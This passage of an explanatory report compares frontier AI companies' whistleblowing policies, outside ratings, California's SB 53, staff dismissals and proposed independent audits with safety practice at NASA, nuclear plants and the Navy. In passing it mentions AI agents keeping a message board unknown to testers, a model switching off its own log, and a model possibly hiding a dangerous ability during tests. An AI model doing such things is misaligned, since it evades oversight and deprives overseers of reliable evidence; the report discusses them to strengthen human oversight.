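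In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from what it calls AI safety concerns. OpenAI formally investigates credible reports of misconduct, which includes deliberately breaking the company's safety rules. It aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It also reviews safety concerns, such as a weak safeguard or a gap in the launch process, but it sets no deadline and stresses that the review is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff and relevant experts check whether "the right decision makers" are acting on "sufficient information". If they are, the reviewers may leave the decision unchanged.

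That check could have helped in July 2026, when the people who restarted OpenAI's cybersecurity tests did not know about the agents' message board. Someone on the team that had seen the board in May could have reported it, and compliance staff might have noticed who hadn't been told. But the check would have done little at Morton Thiokol, where managers heard their engineers' fears in full before overruling them.

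The hypothetical engineer who found 3 odd runs in 40 could report them under this policy without waiting for her rerun, because OpenAI invites staff to report anything that "feels off". She would still be short of time, because the launch is only four days away.

Anthropic published its procedure in December 2025. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, pointed out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. The Responsible Scaling Officer was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, who helped lead the research that a report might criticise. NASA's technical authorities, by contrast, have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The wider choice of recipients in 2026 partly fixes this conflict.

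Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies that outsiders can't read. Most of what is known about those internal policies comes from DeepMind's answers to *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. DeepMind said that staff who report a concern get an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, staff may go to its leaders or to regulators. OpenAI and xAI promised no deadlines in the same survey.

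### How outsiders rate the policies

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies' policies against ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. A policy that followed the standard would have scored 8.35 out of 10. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) published grades from seven outside experts. Three of the four indicators behind its governance grade concern whistleblowing, including how each company has treated people who speak up.

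| Company | Policy score, July 2025 (out of 10) | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.56 | C |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | B |
| Meta | 2.44 | D+ |
| xAI | 2.32 | F |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | C− |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0 | F |

The 2025 scores predate the current policies at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also depend partly on how easily people can find a policy, which may be why DeepMind scored so poorly despite its strong survey answers. A good written policy isn't enough on its own. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

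*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Risk culture counted towards the governance score, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight and transparency. The median governance score was 20 per cent.

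Only four of the 12 companies scored anything for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored nothing for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised in writing, so a company with careful staff but a vague framework would score badly. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its risk officer because it described the position in detail, but that description doesn't show how independent the officer is.

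Data on what happens to reports would be better evidence. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation. In December 2025 it called Anthropic the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system, though Anthropic had shared figures on the system's use only informally. Such figures would need careful reading, because Edmondson's study of hospital wards showed that a healthier team can produce more reports. At Millstone, the regulator learned more because it also knew how many of the concerns investigators had confirmed.

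### Reporting to the authorities

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing employees who report violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the matter. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation, which partly makes up for the lack of a deadline in OpenAI's policy.

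The protection has two limits. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The invented engineer would struggle to argue from three odd test runs that the danger meets this definition.

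An employee would have a simpler case if her company had broken its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can remove promises from them.

The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive protects former employees, job applicants and contractors as well as current staff. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. OpenAI applies its European terms only in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, so those terms give little protection to its researchers in San Francisco.

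US senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* (2026). It would protect people nationwide who report a serious danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

The best-known report to an outside authority came before any of these laws. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that such agreements might be stopping staff from talking to regulators (Grassley, 2024). The complaint was about the right to speak, and no equally well-known case concerns a test result. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised annual summaries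 of employees' reports under SB 53, which should show whether people are using the law.

AIWI warns that internal channels can be dangerous for the people who use them. It cites SEC figures in which 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, while 95 per cent of retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two groups probably aren't comparable, because the first includes only successful cases, but if they were, reporting internally first would make retaliation about six times as likely. An employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to offer anonymity.

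### Dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI fired his colleague Pavel Izmailov at the same time and accused both of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had earlier sent some board members a memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient", and that the company had warned him about the memo. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had checked for sensitive details before sharing. Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

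The latest dismissals came shortly before 8 October 2026, when Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang announced that OpenAI had fired them. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

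Balesni worked with other companies on preserving that ability. He said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. In their published letter, the three say he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

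OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In the statement, which Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it generally keeps employment matters private. This is a legitimate reason for saying little, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the most serious part of the accusation.

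In both years OpenAI said the dismissals were over confidentiality, while at least some of those dismissed said they were over their criticism. Both can be right, since an employer may overlook a rule for everyone else but enforce it against a critic. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other researchers who had shared similar material with outsiders.

These cases also show a gap in OpenAI's policy. The company promises not to punish staff who report to "outside authorities", meaning government bodies. METR is a non-profit, so the promise doesn't cover a researcher whose job is to talk to it if she tells it more than her managers want. Staff also may not disclose trade secrets except in legally protected reports, according to OpenAI's summary of the policy (OpenAI, 2026).

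After the two dismissals at Millstone in 1997, the plant's owner required a board of senior managers to review every serious punishment before it was imposed. OpenAI has not said whether anyone independent of the researchers' managers reviewed their dismissals. Even if the company was right to dismiss them, colleagues who know only the public account may conclude that working with outsiders is risky. Milliken's interviewees often learned to keep quiet from what had happened to someone else.

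### Outside evaluators and auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from its work with METR. In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI reaffirmed the commitment and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors.

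Evaluators who stay for months could learn things that METR's reviewers could not in six days at OpenAI's offices. They could follow a worrying result from the first message to the launch meeting and see which summary left it out. But the pledge gives them no authority to stop a launch, and the AI company can end their contract because it is voluntary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also places inspectors at every American nuclear plant, but it employs them itself, can shut a plant, and normally reassigns each inspector within seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

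Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, proposes a fuller system with Dreksler and other colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Independent auditors would check companies' safety claims using confidential information, including training methods, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would also see how a company divides its computing power, which would have let someone outside OpenAI check whether the Superalignment team was getting its promised 20 per cent.

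The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve the third or fourth level.

Brundage and colleagues expect a company's culture and governance to change slowly, so they propose that auditors review these in depth from time to time. Auditors would also reassess a company after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for faster changes, such as in a model's behaviour after an update. To protect the auditors' independence, companies would disclose financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. The proposal also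 calls for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Little Harbor's contract at Millstone had similar safeguards, but Little Harbor worked under a regulator's order. Brundage and colleagues would instead rely partly on insurers and government purchasing rules to encourage audits.

### What carries over from older industries

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. Throughout the information technology industry, they see the conditions that preceded older disasters, including relentlessly rushed work and a culture of "no bad news".

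Events at OpenAI support the comparison. Its trial of the GPT-4o update measured whether users liked the model, and BP's injury rate measured everyday accidents. Managers at each company took reassurance from the figure about a danger it did not measure. The leaders who restarted the cybersecurity tests did not know a crucial fact that others in the company knew, much like the officials above Mulloy before Challenger's launch. The on-call staff in June needed a reason to stop the test, just as Lund felt he needed proof that the boosters were unsafe.

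The remedies for such failures mostly concern who hears a warning, who pays the person who gives it and who has to prove their case. A company can change these without understanding how a neural network works. Stelling and colleagues provide some support for this. They imagined a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion, and it would score 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

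### What doesn't carry over easily

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme works partly because everyone agrees that its aims are to keep the sea out and get the submarine back to the surface. AI companies have few criteria as clear. All 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Without a standard, it is also harder to notice when people start accepting more danger. The shuttle's design allowed no damage to the O-rings, so investigators could trace each exception NASA made. If a developer has never decided how often a model may switch off its own log, its staff have no limit to check each case against and can't record any of them as an exception.

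Findings about AI are also more ambiguous than many warnings in older industries. A sailor who halts flights because he sees a tool on the flight deck usually knows within minutes whether he was right, but a tester who delays a model may never find out. Unlike a rubber seal, an advanced model might also hide a dangerous ability during a test, which would make the evidence misleading.

Aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes, and Kroll and colleagues quote the industry's saying that "checklists are written in blood". They want AI companies to learn from harm in the same way, but they reject talk of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from the systems people use now. Coxon and Robinson fear such a catastrophe, and Robinson called for nuclear-style care because nobody could learn from an irreversible one. AI companies can improve as airlines did if Kroll and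 colleagues are right about where the danger lies, but if Robinson is right, near misses such as the Hugging Face attack matter much more because companies would have to learn what they need from those.

The speed of change is a further difficulty, though it affects some arrangements far more than others.

| Arrangement | Does it need stable technology? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying each part against fixed evidence, as SUBSAFE does | Yes | A weld test can stay valid for years, but a test of one model may say little about the next |
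| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Mostly | Companies have to revise the tests as models improve |
| Shared reports of near misses | Partly | Technical details go out of date, but accounts of how a warning got lost do not |
| Separate funding and managers for people who can object | No | It depends on who controls budgets and careers |
| A formal route for taking a disagreement to the top | No | It works for any kind of decision |
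| Independent review before a punishment | No | It concerns how managers treat people |
| Stopping unless someone can show that an alarm is false | Mostly not | The default can stay the same, though staff must keep updating what sets off the alarm |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a version of the last arrangement, a 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts. AI companies have made less progress on separating funding and careers. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. The power to overrule isn't a fault in itself, since NASA's Administrator also had it and used it against his technical experts in 2006. But those experts were in a stronger position because the shuttle programme did not control their funding.

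Copying arrangements one at a time is also risky. Kroll and colleagues warn against isolated fixes and "risk-reduction rituals", such as audits of a model alone, that nobody has shown to make anything safer. A hotline could become such a ritual if staff are afraid to use it. Kroll and colleagues do recommend steps such as senior roles for safety staff, honest reviews after near misses and rewards for habitual critics, but they expect these to reduce risk without eliminating it.

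Culture also takes longer to change than policy. Changing it took Millstone about two years with its reactors shut, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. A developer may also hire so fast that its culture changes between audits. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of them will have arrived since the last annual audit. Auditors would therefore need to interview newcomers separately to find out whether they had learned from their colleagues that it was safe to delay a launch.
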